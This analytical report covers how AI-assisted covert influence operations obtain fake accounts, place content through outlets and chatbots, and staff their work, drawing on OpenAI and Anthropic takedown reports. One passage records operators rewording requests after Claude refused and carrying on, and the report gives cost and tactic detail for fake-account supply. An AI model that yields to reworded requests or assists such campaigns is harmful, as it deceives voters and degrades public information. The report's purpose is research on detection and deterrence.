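Exposure can also make operators give up a tool. The Stop News campaign relied heavily on AI-generated images in 2024, but VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, found that its use of them fell "drastically" after Meta and OpenAI described the campaign. It's hard to tell from exposed operations alone how often this happens.

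The loss from a mistake also depends on which account it is posted from. An operator who posts a chatbot's refusal from a new account with no followers loses an account worth very little. A persona with years of history and thousands of followers is much harder to replace, so paying someone $0.25 to read each of its posts is cheap by comparison.

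## Getting and keeping accounts that pass as real

An operation that can generate its own posts still needs accounts to publish them and replacements for the ones platforms remove. GoLaxy's staff considered accounts a bottleneck even while the company advertised hundreds of humanlike ones. The dispute is over whether software can now supply accounts that last, and whether an operation without them lacks people or money.

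### Four jobs, mostly bought

Registering an account means filling in a form and often solving a puzzle meant to stop bots. Software can fill in the form, and operators can pay services that send the puzzles to low-paid workers. According to *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026), these services charge $1 to $4 per thousand puzzles. People still do this work, but the operator doesn't have to hire or manage them.

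Most platforms then text a code to check that the new account is linked to a real phone. Operators can buy these codes from firms that keep thousands of SIM cards, the chips that connect a phone to a mobile network.

The account then needs a history, because a profile with no past or friends looks suspicious to platforms and other users. Aging an account takes time but almost no work. Meta (2026) found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, and thinks they were probably stock left to age. Meta listed them under fraud, not influence operations, but a seller of old accounts could supply either. The account also needs posts, friends and followers, which workers at the IRA built up by hand.

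Replacing a lost account means doing all three jobs again. The first two take minutes, so the labor question is mostly about the history.

### What a verification code costs

The best price data come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which has tracked the market in verification codes daily since July 2024. It covers more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, analyzes the first full year of data, to July 2025, and the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* summarizes that year's data.

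| Platform | Average price, all countries | Country | Average price, all platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | Japan | $4.93 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | Australia | $3.24 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 | United States | $0.26 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 | United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Facebook | $0.08 | Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. Each country has both, so their prices can't show how much an ID rule adds by itself.

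WhatsApp and Telegram accounts cost more partly because other users can see the account's phone number, so an operator who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. On Facebook, an account registered in a country where registration is cheap can post about an election in a country where it is expensive, and few readers will notice.

In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the average price also rose by 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp. The researchers found no such link for platforms like Facebook and Instagram. They suspect that influence operations were buying accounts, but scammers may also be busier before elections, and it's impossible to tell from a price what the buyer did with the code. A 15 percent increase on $1.02 is about 15 cents, too little to deter a buyer with a budget.

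These figures are an imperfect measure of what operators pay. The index uses a handful of large vendors that publish both prices and stock. According to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*, it weights each price by the number of codes available, so plentiful cheap codes pull the average down. State operators often have their own supply and may never use this market. The codes also fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one big provider's codes worked 21 percent of the time and another's over 90 percent. At the average price of a Facebook code, a buyer who had to pay for failures would spend about $0.38 per working account with the first provider and $0.09 with the second. The researchers attribute much of the difference to virtual numbers, which platforms recognize more easily than physical SIM cards.

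One phone number can also serve several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) calculate the savings in *Identity Amortization*. If a number costs *K* and supports up to *m* accounts, each with a further cost *c*, using it for all *m* lowers the cost per account from *K* + *c* to *K*/*m* + *c*. Using published verification prices, they find that assuming a separate number for each account overstates the cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

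The proportional saving depends on *c*, which includes labor. Suppose a number costs $1 and supports five accounts. If each account needs another $0.10, sharing the number cuts the cost per account from $1.10 to $0.30. If each needs $10 of labor to build a persona, sharing cuts it only from $11.00 to $10.20. Cheap phone numbers therefore help an operator who wants throwaway accounts far more than one who wants believable people.

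### Who runs the SIM farms

Police raids show how little labor it takes to supply accounts. In October 2025, Latvian police dismantled a service that offered phone numbers from more than 80 countries. They seized 40,000 SIM cards and 1,200 SIM boxes, devices that each hold many cards, and detained five people. One was the suspected organizer, and police described the others detained in the first raid as technical specialists. Investigators estimated that customers had used the service to create about 50 million accounts, according to the Latvian State Police's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru, kas izmantota tiešsaistes krāpšanās*. That is 1,250 accounts per seized card, so the service must have reused its numbers heavily, replaced its cards often, or both. The known victims were defrauded, and police did not link the service to political campaigns.

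Ukrainian cases are closer to influence operations. In an April 2026 raid in Zhytomyr, police detained one man they accuse of selling more than 3,000 Telegram accounts a month from his home, mainly to Russian intelligence services (Antoniuk, *Ukraine busts ‘bot farm’ supplying thousands of fake Telegram accounts*). He had nearly 2,000 SIM cards. In an earlier case in Vinnytsia, three people with a rented garage could register up to 500 accounts a day, according to the Security Service of Ukraine (*SSU shuts down bot farm that created 500 fake accounts daily*).

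The Vinnytsia group charged up to 20 hryvnias a day to rent one finished account. A man in Kropyvnytskyi planned to sell almost 3,000 accounts at an average of 200 hryvnias, or $6, each, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU shuts down bot farm in Kropyvnytskyi with over 3,000 fake accounts*. That price is roughly six times the average for a WhatsApp code and 75 times the average for a Facebook code, so most of it covers something other than the code, perhaps age, convenience, risk or profit.

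Cambridge's Jon Roozenbeek is mostly right that phone numbers are a "choke point" because every fake account starts with one. However, the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU shuts down ‘factory’ of fake accounts for Russian information operations* describes two people whose software registered accounts without using mobile services.

American raids have recovered the most SIM cards. Agents found about 300,000 in six vacant offices and apartments in and around New York, according to HSToday's *Homeland Security Uncovers Massive Expansion of Telecom Plot*. Equipment that runs in an empty apartment needs few staff. Since 2024, federal investigators have disrupted 68 SIM farms, used mainly for scam calls and texts, and seized over 500,000 cards, but HSToday's *ICE HSI Dismantles ‘SIM Farms’ in Nationwide Cyber Fraud Crackdown* lists only one criminal arrest and eleven administrative ones. If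 most of the farms' owners are still free, they can buy more cards.

### A thousand accounts on one dashboard

SIM farms supply accounts that somebody then has to maintain. In 2026, Anthropic banned an account linked to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. The firm presented the platform as a defense against disinformation, but in its own documents it advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem."

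The platform managed just over 1,000 fake accounts on X. Its builders used Claude to write the software, which made each new account look active for a time before using it, and then handled routine upkeep. At the IRA's quota of sixteen accounts per worker, a thousand accounts would have needed more than 60 people. Anthropic doesn't give the Turkish firm's headcount, but software was evidently doing much of what the IRA's workers did. The platform had already gone further than the 2025 operation in which Claude decided which posts roughly 100 accounts should like and share.

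The platform also combined census and electoral data to profile voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies, ran a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, and produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. Claude refused some of the requests for this work, but the operators reworded them and carried on.

The dashboards recorded likes and views for each target. For one senior government official's account, the operator reported figures in the millions. Anthropic couldn't verify them, and a firm that sells engagement has an obvious incentive to report high numbers. Even if the counts are accurate, the operator's own accounts may have produced most of the views. Anthropic found no sign that the content had reached authentic communities and rated the operation Category Two. The firm also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator,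 apparently without success.

This is good evidence that software can keep many accounts working, but weaker evidence that it can make them believable, because an account that only adds views or likes never has to convince anyone who looks at its profile. Anthropic also doesn't say how long the accounts lasted or how many of them X removed.

### Plans for accounts that last

The operators of the Chinese campaign against American data centers, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", asked ChatGPT to write and polish work reports. According to those reports, they aimed to establish persistent, credible accounts, attract audiences with appealing images, and keep the accounts active by anticipating what platforms would do.

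One report on Facebook called for trustworthy personas with everyday lives, who would post about lifestyle, current affairs and their professions before anything else. The accounts would interact with each other so that their posts seemed to have a natural following. It also called for backup accounts, so even a team that planned for the long term expected to lose some.

IRA staff had built personas such as "Natalya Drozdova" in much the same way, but with different tools. The later operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. They also asked it to pull usernames out of text, add links to them and format the results for worksheets, which suggests people still tracked at least some of the work in spreadsheets.

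The operators seem to have planned better than they executed. The posts that OpenAI found were on X, under hashtags such as #capacityauction, which few people worried about their electricity bill would use, and #datacentersuccess, which doesn't suit a campaign against data centers. OpenAI found no meaningful breakout. It didn't publish the age or number of the accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether the operators had patiently built the personas they described or had only written reports about them for their clients.

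The "Tech and Tariffs" accounts were much less established. One group was created in late 2025, and by June 2026 X appeared to have suspended all of them without help from OpenAI.

### How long fake accounts survive

No platform publishes the age at which it removes fake accounts, but Facebook's figures allow a rough estimate. If the number of fake accounts is fairly steady, their average lifetime is the number in existence divided by the number removed per day.

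The number of fake accounts Facebook removes varies a good deal from quarter to quarter. Meta told the UK Parliament that it acted against 1.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 and 687 million in the second quarter of 2025. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under a European code of conduct, gives 692 million for the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion for the fourth. In the same report, Meta estimates that fake accounts made up 4 percent of daily users in the third quarter and 5 percent in the fourth.

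Social Media Today puts Facebook's monthly users at more than 3 billion. Four percent of 3 billion is 120 million fake accounts. Removing 692 million in a quarter is 7.5 million a day, so the average fake account lasted about 16 days. The same calculation for the fourth quarter gives 12 to 13 days. Meta's percentages refer to daily users, however, and with 2 billion daily users the estimates fall to about 11 and 8 days.

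An average lifetime of one or two weeks is a poor guide to how long any particular account lasts. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the company often detects fake accounts within minutes of their creation. If 95 percent were removed almost at once, the other 5 percent would have to last an average of 320 days for the overall average to be 16 days. The real proportion is unknown, but the fake accounts that readers encounter probably last much longer than the typical fake account.

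Influence operations also account for very few of these removals. Most fake accounts exist for spam or money, and Meta's count includes harmless ones, such as personal profiles for pets. The 575,000 Pakistani accounts, a huge number for any known influence operation, equal less than two hours of Facebook's removals in the third quarter of 2025. Meta's systems found 99.9 percent of the removed accounts before any user reported them, but that percentage leaves out accounts nobody has found, so it doesn't show that Meta finds nearly every fake.

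TikTok's figures are even less useful because they come without an estimate of how many fake accounts remained. TikTok removed 147.7 million fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025, according to Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* (2026), and 86.3 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to B360 Nepal's *TikTok releases Q1 2026 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The fall could mean that there were fewer fake accounts or that TikTok got worse at detecting them.

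How long accounts last varies widely between operations. The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi reportedly lost nearly 200 accounts within days. Most of the commenting accounts around the French network of fake news sites were created in June and July 2025, and the network was still spreading links through X accounts on September 11, so some probably lasted at least six weeks. In Zhytomyr, Ukrainian authorities blocked nearly 20,000 profiles. At the suspect's rate of 3,000 a month, producing that many would take more than six months, which suggests that many Telegram accounts had survived for months, unless he had once produced them much faster or some of the profiles came from elsewhere.

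### When labor is the obstacle and when it is money

How long accounts last determines whether operators can afford to build them by hand. The table shows the yearly cost of keeping 1,000 accounts alive, using the account lifetimes from the Facebook example. The last row assumes ten hours of work on each persona at $5 an hour, near the middle of Musser's wage range. The figures exclude the cost of running the accounts.

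| Type of account | Cost of each | Yearly cost if accounts last 16 days | Yearly cost if accounts last 320 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered and verified only | $0.10 | $2,300 | $110 |
| Bought ready-made, at the Kropyvnytskyi price | $6 | $137,000 | $6,800 |
| Built by hand | $50 | $1.1 million | $57,000 |

Throwaway accounts require little labor or money. But hand-built personas that last 16 days would take about 228,000 hours of work a year, or more than 110 full-time staff. If they lasted 320 days, six people could do the work. Better detection can therefore greatly increase the staff needed by shortening the personas' lives, even if each one takes the same amount of work.

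A language model can write a year of small talk about gardening for a few cents, so the ten hours of work could shrink to a few minutes. A detailed persona would then cost about as much as a ready-made account, and the operator could treat it as replaceable. Friends and followers are harder to get, because real people have to accept the persona and most of the ones for sale are fake.

Identity checks should push the price up again, but so far they have done so unevenly. After Russia banned registration by third parties, vendors stopped selling codes for Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept selling codes for other countries. In India, police say a SIM card sales agent misused customers' fingerprints to register cards in their names. He and a partner allegedly supplied about 21,000 codes at roughly 100 rupees each (The Pioneer, *Ahmedabad 'boss scam' probe uncovers 4,500 SIM cards, links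 to China, Pakistan*, 2026). That is about a dollar, close to the world average price for a WhatsApp code, so the fingerprint check apparently didn't make accounts expensive even though it made a corrupt insider necessary.

Stricter checks also inconvenience real users, and platforms already make mistakes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at about 91 percent on Facebook, which implies roughly one action in eleven was wrong, though the figure covers every kind of violation. Maleki and colleagues recommend limiting how many accounts one phone number can support, which raises the cost of getting a thousand accounts without affecting someone who needs only one.

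On present evidence, automation clearly has the advantage over detection when accounts only have to exist. Detection probably still has the advantage when people must believe the accounts are real, because exposed operations with many accounts rarely show signs of real followings. This evidence is thin and comes only from operations that were caught.

### Measuring the cost of a live account

The most useful figure would be the cost of keeping one believable account running for a day. The Cambridge index records the price of a verification code but not what happens to the account afterward. Removal totals don't measure this cost either, because they rise both when operators create more accounts and when platforms get better at finding them.

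Platforms could supply half of the answer by publishing the age of fake accounts at removal, grouped by the month they were created, with influence operations separated from spam. Researchers could supply the other half by buying a batch of ready-made accounts every quarter, with a platform's consent, and recording how many were still active after a day, a week and three months. The platform's enforcement staff would not be told which accounts were in the study. A batch of about 350 accounts, costing $2,100 at $6 each, would be enough to detect a change in three-month survival from 30 to 40 percent.

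If the cost per live day fell from one quarter to the next, automation would be outpacing detection and identity checks, and if it rose, the reverse would be true. Investigators would still need staff records like the ones that leaked from St Petersburg to learn how many hours of work went into each account.

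## Reaching audiences through trusted people and outlets

An operation that can't build its own following can try to reach people through newspapers, radio stations, research institutes and popular commentators that already have audiences who trust them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that, across the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed, those that got into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Traditionally, someone has had to pitch editors, hire staff or negotiate a contract to get that access. If AI agents can do this too, the argument that AI doesn't solve distribution is much weaker.

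### Articles under invented names

Influence operations used fake columnists before language models existed. In 2016 a Russian persona placed articles on several real alternative news sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. In 2019 The Intercept reported a defector's claim that "Heshmat Alavi", a commentator on Iran, was a persona run by a team from the Mojahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition group.

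The Russian operation that OpenAI named "No Bell" used the same method with ChatGPT. Many of its articles appeared on African news sites under the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of Godsin in Norway's national research database or the university's library, and his author photo matched a photo of a law student in St Petersburg. The byline appeared on 53 articles, including one in South Africa's *Sunday Independent*.

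The records show at least two people at work, the ChatGPT user and a manager whose detailed edits the user pasted in. Some of the sites' editors can't have been very demanding, since one Ghanaian site ran an article that had become garbled when someone deleted the dashes to hide its AI origin. OpenAI doesn't explain how the articles reached these sites, so a local contact or a payment may have mattered more than the writing.

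The same uncertainty affects "Trolling Stone", the campaign for the alleged cult leader Konstantin Rudnev. It involved people in more countries than most campaigns, with a hired operator in Pakistan and other users in Armenia, Uruguay and probably Argentina and Kazakhstan. One of its articles, published under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist, attacked *Rolling Stone*'s coverage of Rudnev. A Russian-speaking user had edited the text in ChatGPT the day before it appeared.

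An operation can also pay an outlet to publish its articles instead of persuading it to. In an earlier case, OpenAI found that news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador had published articles from a likely Chinese operation, often on the day ChatGPT produced them. One article was labeled "sponsored", and the operator had also asked ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a Latin American news outlet. If the operation paid for its placements, more writers or better agents would not have gotten it many more placements.

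The best record of how pitching works comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026. One of the two operations it covers, "Bogus Bylines", invented seven authors and used them to place almost 100 articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Mina (2026) explains in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that the operators gave ChatGPT a draft, asked how well it met a particular outlet's submission guidelines, approved revisions, and then asked for a covering email to the editor. Several of the invented authors had social media profiles and earlier articles that an editor could find by searching for their names.

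A column by one of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", appeared in the *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly newspaper in Florida. The publisher, David Adlerstein, did not check who Hoskins was because the column came from PeaceVoice, an organization that had supplied the paper with articles for years. The operators therefore only had to convince PeaceVoice. Placing articles on Daily Kos, a progressive American site, was even easier, because anyone can post in its community section without an editor seeing the text first.

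Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the articles appeared in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. That figure is an upper limit on a potential audience, and nobody has published readership numbers for the articles. It is more useful to compare the articles with the batches of social media comments that the same operators generated, which drew little engagement. OpenAI put the articles in Category Four and the comments in Category Two. Part of that gap reflects how easily publication in a small outlet qualifies for Category Four, but the people and the AI model were the same, so publishing through outlets rather than in comments probably explains most of the rest.

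The operation's hundred articles between July 2025 and October 2026 come to six or seven a month, which one fluent writer could manage. ChatGPT's main contribution was therefore probably fluency. Clemson's Darren Linvill makes this point in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), saying that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to get such articles published a few years ago.

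### Radio and state broadcasters

The Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic already had a station, Radio Lengo Songo, before it started using AI. Anthropic banned the account of a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, who supplied the topics and talking points and used Claude to turn them into scripts, graphics and posts. Anthropic believes this person was the local media coordinator for Politology, an organization that grew out of the Wagner Group's influence work and reportedly came under Russian foreign intelligence in late 2023.

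One coordinator could produce a lot of material this way, but the station still had employees, and the coordinator used Claude to help manage them. The coordinator had Claude draft their contracts, which required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and asked it which employees to keep and which to fire.

The operators also got their material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on SputnikPro, a Russian state program that trains foreign journalists, in exchange for airtime. An AI agent could have written the letter proposing the deal, but it would have needed a training program to offer. Anthropic gives no listener figures. It based its Category Four rating on the daily broadcasts, the Telegram channels that amplified them and the local outlets that carried the content.

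Russian state media used Claude in a similar way. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users worked as one-person editorial desks. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles for the outlet's Telegram channel and for the news agency RIA Novosti. The former editor also amplified fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025. A contractor supervised by a Sputnik producer wrote Latin American Spanish for the outlet. An employee of a state-owned broadcaster prepared captions and voiceover scripts, at least one of which went on air.

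Anthropic says this output would normally have taken a whole team of trained editorial staff. That is good evidence of saved labor, but there is little evidence about reach. The matches Anthropic found ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to broadcast copy with an unknown audience, and it couldn't tell how much of the outlets' output had passed through Claude. Because these users were insiders, their success shows how few writers a broadcaster needs once it has an audience, but has little bearing on whether an outsider's agent could get on the air.

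### Institutes with real employees

A fake institution gives an operation a name that editors and experts may take seriously. The International Burke Institute, which Russian operators used ChatGPT to promote, tried to build such a name by naming famous people as experts on its website, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. Fortune (2026) contacted one listed author who hadn't known the site was using her name, and found that others had died before the institute existed. The list also included at least three current and former Council on Foreign Relations experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

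Copying names and papers takes almost no labor, but the institute's low Category Three rating suggests that doing so didn't bring it much reach. OpenAI also found traces of a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, though their relationship to the operators in Russia is unclear. If they were working for the operation, it still needed people to appear in person, even though the institute was built largely from stolen text.

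"Dark Clark", the other operation in OpenAI's October report, relied on people much more. It was built around the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Russian operators appear to have controlled the center through an invented director, "Mia Clark". They recruited people in Latin America to interview experts and write reports. OpenAI believes these employees worked in good faith, unaware of who was behind the center. Much of what the center published seems to have been the employees' original research.

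The operators could have generated those reports with ChatGPT for almost nothing, but they hired researchers, presumably because a local person can get interviews and vouch for the center. They mostly used ChatGPT to write updates for their superiors. According to *OpenAI 揭發俄羅斯伊朗假記者 AI 虛假身分滲透西方媒體* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the case, it also helped with staff pay and hiring decisions. The operators also generated cruder material, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and a few of the resulting claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

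The operators had their biggest success without the center or its staff. They claimed that in May 2026 they used a fake email address to pose as a regional education authority in Lima, Peru, and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Many Ukrainians admire Bandera as a nationalist leader, but many Poles revile him because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. The story reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who profess support for Bandera.

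OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it has disrupted at that level. The operation is the best evidence so far that correspondence alone can get an operation's message to a politician, and an AI agent could have written and sent that correspondence. But the rating reflects one politician's response, and nobody knows how many similar tricks failed. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Apparent success has misled OpenAI before, when the "Stop News" campaign seemed to have formed media partnerships that OpenAI later judged were probably fictional.

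The two operations with the best results in this group may also share a parent organization. OpenAI saw signs that Dark Clark was connected to Politology, the organization that Anthropic linked to the radio station. If both links are right, these cases are weaker evidence of what any operator with a chatbot can achieve than of what a former Wagner network can do with the experience, money and contacts it already had.

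### What commentators cost

Paying people who already have followers is the most direct way to buy an audience. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in a September 2024 indictment that two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT channeled nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company, widely identified as Tenet Media. The company hired well-known right-leaning American commentators. One contract was worth $400,000 a month for four videos a week, plus a $100,000 signing bonus. Another paid $100,000 per video.

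Tenet posted nearly 2,000 videos in less than a year that drew more than 16 million views on YouTube. Counting only YouTube, that is about 8,000 views per video, at a cost of roughly 60 cents per view. Two of the commentators had 2.4 million and 1.3 million YouTube subscribers of their own, so most of their followers evidently didn't come with them to the new channel, despite its very large budget.

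According to the indictment, the company's founders knew the money was Russian, but those two commentators did not. They were told it came from "Eduard Grigoriann", a wealthy European investor who didn't exist. A language model could easily write an investor's biography and emails, but it could not supply the $10 million, and people offered a contract of that size have every reason to ask who is paying.

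Small payments attract less suspicion. Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the invented stories about President Zelenskyy, also makes fake videos. In November 2024 the man who ran an American X account told CNN that a pro-Kremlin activist had paid him $100 to post one, in which a supposed Haitian immigrant claimed to have voted illegally in Georgia. An AI agent with access to money could probably make hundreds of such offers, but each would buy only one post, and anyone who received an offer could report it.

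Flattering influencers costs even less. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese operators who used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States, a tactic that seemed new to OpenAI. Agents could supply any amount of encouragement at almost no cost. Encouragement can probably only get influencers to do more of what they already wanted to do, but that would be enough for some operations.

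### Chatbots as a route with no intermediary

All these routes depend on a person agreeing to spread the message. Spreading it through chatbots may not, because a model that searches the web or is trained on it can repeat a false claim it finds there without anyone having pitched it.

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated, and researchers at the network analysis firm Graphika and elsewhere linked it to Storm-1516. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the video had an audience of more than 850,000 in the first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Some of those views may be fake. *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found signs of inflated views on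 election videos from "Matryoshka", another Russian operation.

The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. The sources that AI Overview cited didn't mention the matter. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's analysis, argues that when AI tools repeat a claim, they give it "the authority of an answer rather than a post".

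The chatbots' answers required no extra labor from Storm-1516, and Brandt thinks the campaign may have benefited by accident. The evidence doesn't show how many voters were affected. People would rarely ask a chatbot about the accusation unless they had already heard it, so the answers may have confirmed the story for some of the video's viewers without bringing it to many new people. The answers also date from the first 24 hours, when few reliable sources had covered the video. Brandt describes this as a data void, a subject on which searches find little trustworthy material.

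The Pravda network looks like a deliberate attempt to reach chatbots. Its around 150 websites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year. The sites attract so few human visitors that some researchers think their real purpose is to fill search results and training data.

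Audits disagree about whether the network gets chatbots to repeat its claims. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and they repeated the claims in about 33 percent of their answers. A few months later Alyukov and colleagues audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Only 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed or unverified.

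Much of the difference comes from the questions. NewsGuard asked only about claims the Pravda network was known to have pushed, and a third of its prompts imitated someone trying to produce disinformation. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses but a poor guide to what ordinary users see. A chatbot that repeats a claim also may not have got it from the network, since other sites carry the same stories. Links are better evidence, and 56 of NewsGuard's 450 answers, or about 12 percent, linked to the network's sites, which is much closer to the 8 percent in the later audit.

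Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the references came from data voids, not from successful Russian manipulation of the models. The Talarico case fits that explanation well. Chatbots seem most likely to repeat a false claim when it is new or obscure, and less likely once reliable outlets have written about it. Publishing ten thousand articles a day may therefore achieve little on well-covered subjects, even if software makes it cheap. This route needs the least labor of any, but it works mainly for new or obscure claims, and a few AI companies could limit it further by having their chatbots say when the evidence is thin.

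### Whether agents can do the asking

Much of the work in these cases is correspondence, which language models do well. The table compares what else each route required. The last column is a judgment based on these few cases.

| Route | What secured the audience | Known cost or staff | Could agents do it by email? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest articles | Editors or suppliers willing to run unknown writers | No reliable headcount | Mostly, at small outlets |
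| Sponsored articles | Payment | Sums unknown | Yes, with a budget |
| Radio | A station, its staff and favors to trade | One coordinator plus employees | No |
| Front institute | Local researchers and their contacts | An unknown number of employees | Partly, by hiring people remotely |
| One influencer's post | A small payment | $100 in one case | Probably, with a budget |
| A show by known commentators | Large contracts | Nearly $10 million | Unlikely |
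| Chatbots | A lack of reliable sources | No intermediary | No email needed |

Guest articles are the easiest to automate, but automating them saves few hours. If editors accept one pitch in twenty, a hundred published articles would take 2,000 pitches, or about 130 a month over the life of Bogus Bylines. At ten minutes each, that is 22 hours a month, far less than a full-time job. An agent would make a real difference only by pitching far more widely, to thousands of small outlets in many languages.

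Editors would probably notice. After the Iranian operation came to light, PeaceVoice tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. Middle East Monitor, which had published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, took down those authors' pages. Each exposure makes it harder for unknown writers, including honest ones, to get published. An editor could also insist on a video call, though that may not work for long. OpenAI has already banned an account that someone used to ask for help installing live face-swapping software, as part of an operation posing as a consulting firm.

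Physical presence is less of an obstacle than it seems, because operators can hire local people. The researchers at the Social Research Center apparently took their instructions from a director who didn't exist. An AI agent could play "Mia Clark" and recruit, brief and pay people in several countries at once. According to Anthropic, the MEK-aligned network that impersonated an Iranian activist has already used a shared AI agent to recruit people inside Iran. Agents like these would replace the operators, but the operation would still be limited by how many local people it could find and afford, and by how long they went without becoming suspicious.

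On this evidence, agents can probably take over most of the pitching and some of the recruiting. They would save little labor on the routes that reached the largest audiences, because those depended mainly on money or on institutions that took years to build. The Peruvian email is the best reason to doubt this conclusion. If tricks like that succeed even once in a thousand attempts, an agent that makes thousands of attempts could get results that a small staff never would.

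A controlled trial could show whether placing guest articles still requires human labor. Researchers would recruit editors who agree, months in advance, to receive some disguised test submissions. They would randomly assign each pitch to an agent working alone or to an experienced human publicist, and give half of the invented authors an introduction from someone the editor already knows. They would withdraw any accepted article before publication. With about 435 pitches in each group, the trial could detect a difference between acceptance rates of 5 and 10 percent. If agents matched the publicists without introductions, this route would need almost no human labor. If introductions accounted for most of the difference in acceptance, the bottleneck would be trust, which sending more email would not overcome.

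Influencers and institutes are harder to test this way, so the evidence would have to come from an exposed operation's own records. Those records would need to show that an agent found the intermediaries, negotiated with them and kept them working for months without a person reading the messages. The outlets' own audience figures would also need to show that real people saw the result.

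## How many people still decide, approve and supervise

The Russian operators behind Dark Clark used ChatGPT to write reports that discussed wage scales and whom to hire and fire (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as writing that this operation and the Iranian one with invented journalists "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". People were plainly still planning and supervising the work. It's harder to tell whether they had to, because an organization can keep managers it no longer needs. The best evidence that they had to would be an operation that did worse after removing its supervisors, but nobody has documented one. The next best evidence comes from operations that had similar models and very different numbers of people.

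### Three hundred operators in one province

The largest claimed staff in any of these cases belongs to China's "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad. OpenAI learned about them from the status reports of the ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement, who claimed 300 operators in one province and equivalent teams elsewhere. The user also claimed thousands of accounts, more than 100 tactics and activity on over 300 foreign platforms. Nimmo called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). But the figures are the user's own, and someone writing to superiors has a reason to exaggerate.

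The user described using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and internal documents, and claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. So these teams had both a large staff and language models, at least for a while. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the headcount may have changed since.

Most of the 300 may have had little to do with foreign audiences. By the user's count, the group made millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands on foreign ones, so the foreign share was below 5 percent. In one update, the user claimed that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms. If the unit was the whole group of 300, which is uncertain, that is about 170 posts each, or less than two days' work under the IRA's quotas. The headcount is therefore poor evidence of how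 many people a foreign campaign needs.

Some of the work also happened offline, and a better language model would not replace the people who did it. The user described plain-clothes officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's family, and operators posing as U.S. immigration officials to warn a dissident.

The campaign against Sanae Takaichi gives the clearest view of what such a staff achieved abroad. In October 2025, after she criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, the user brought ChatGPT a plan with six parts:

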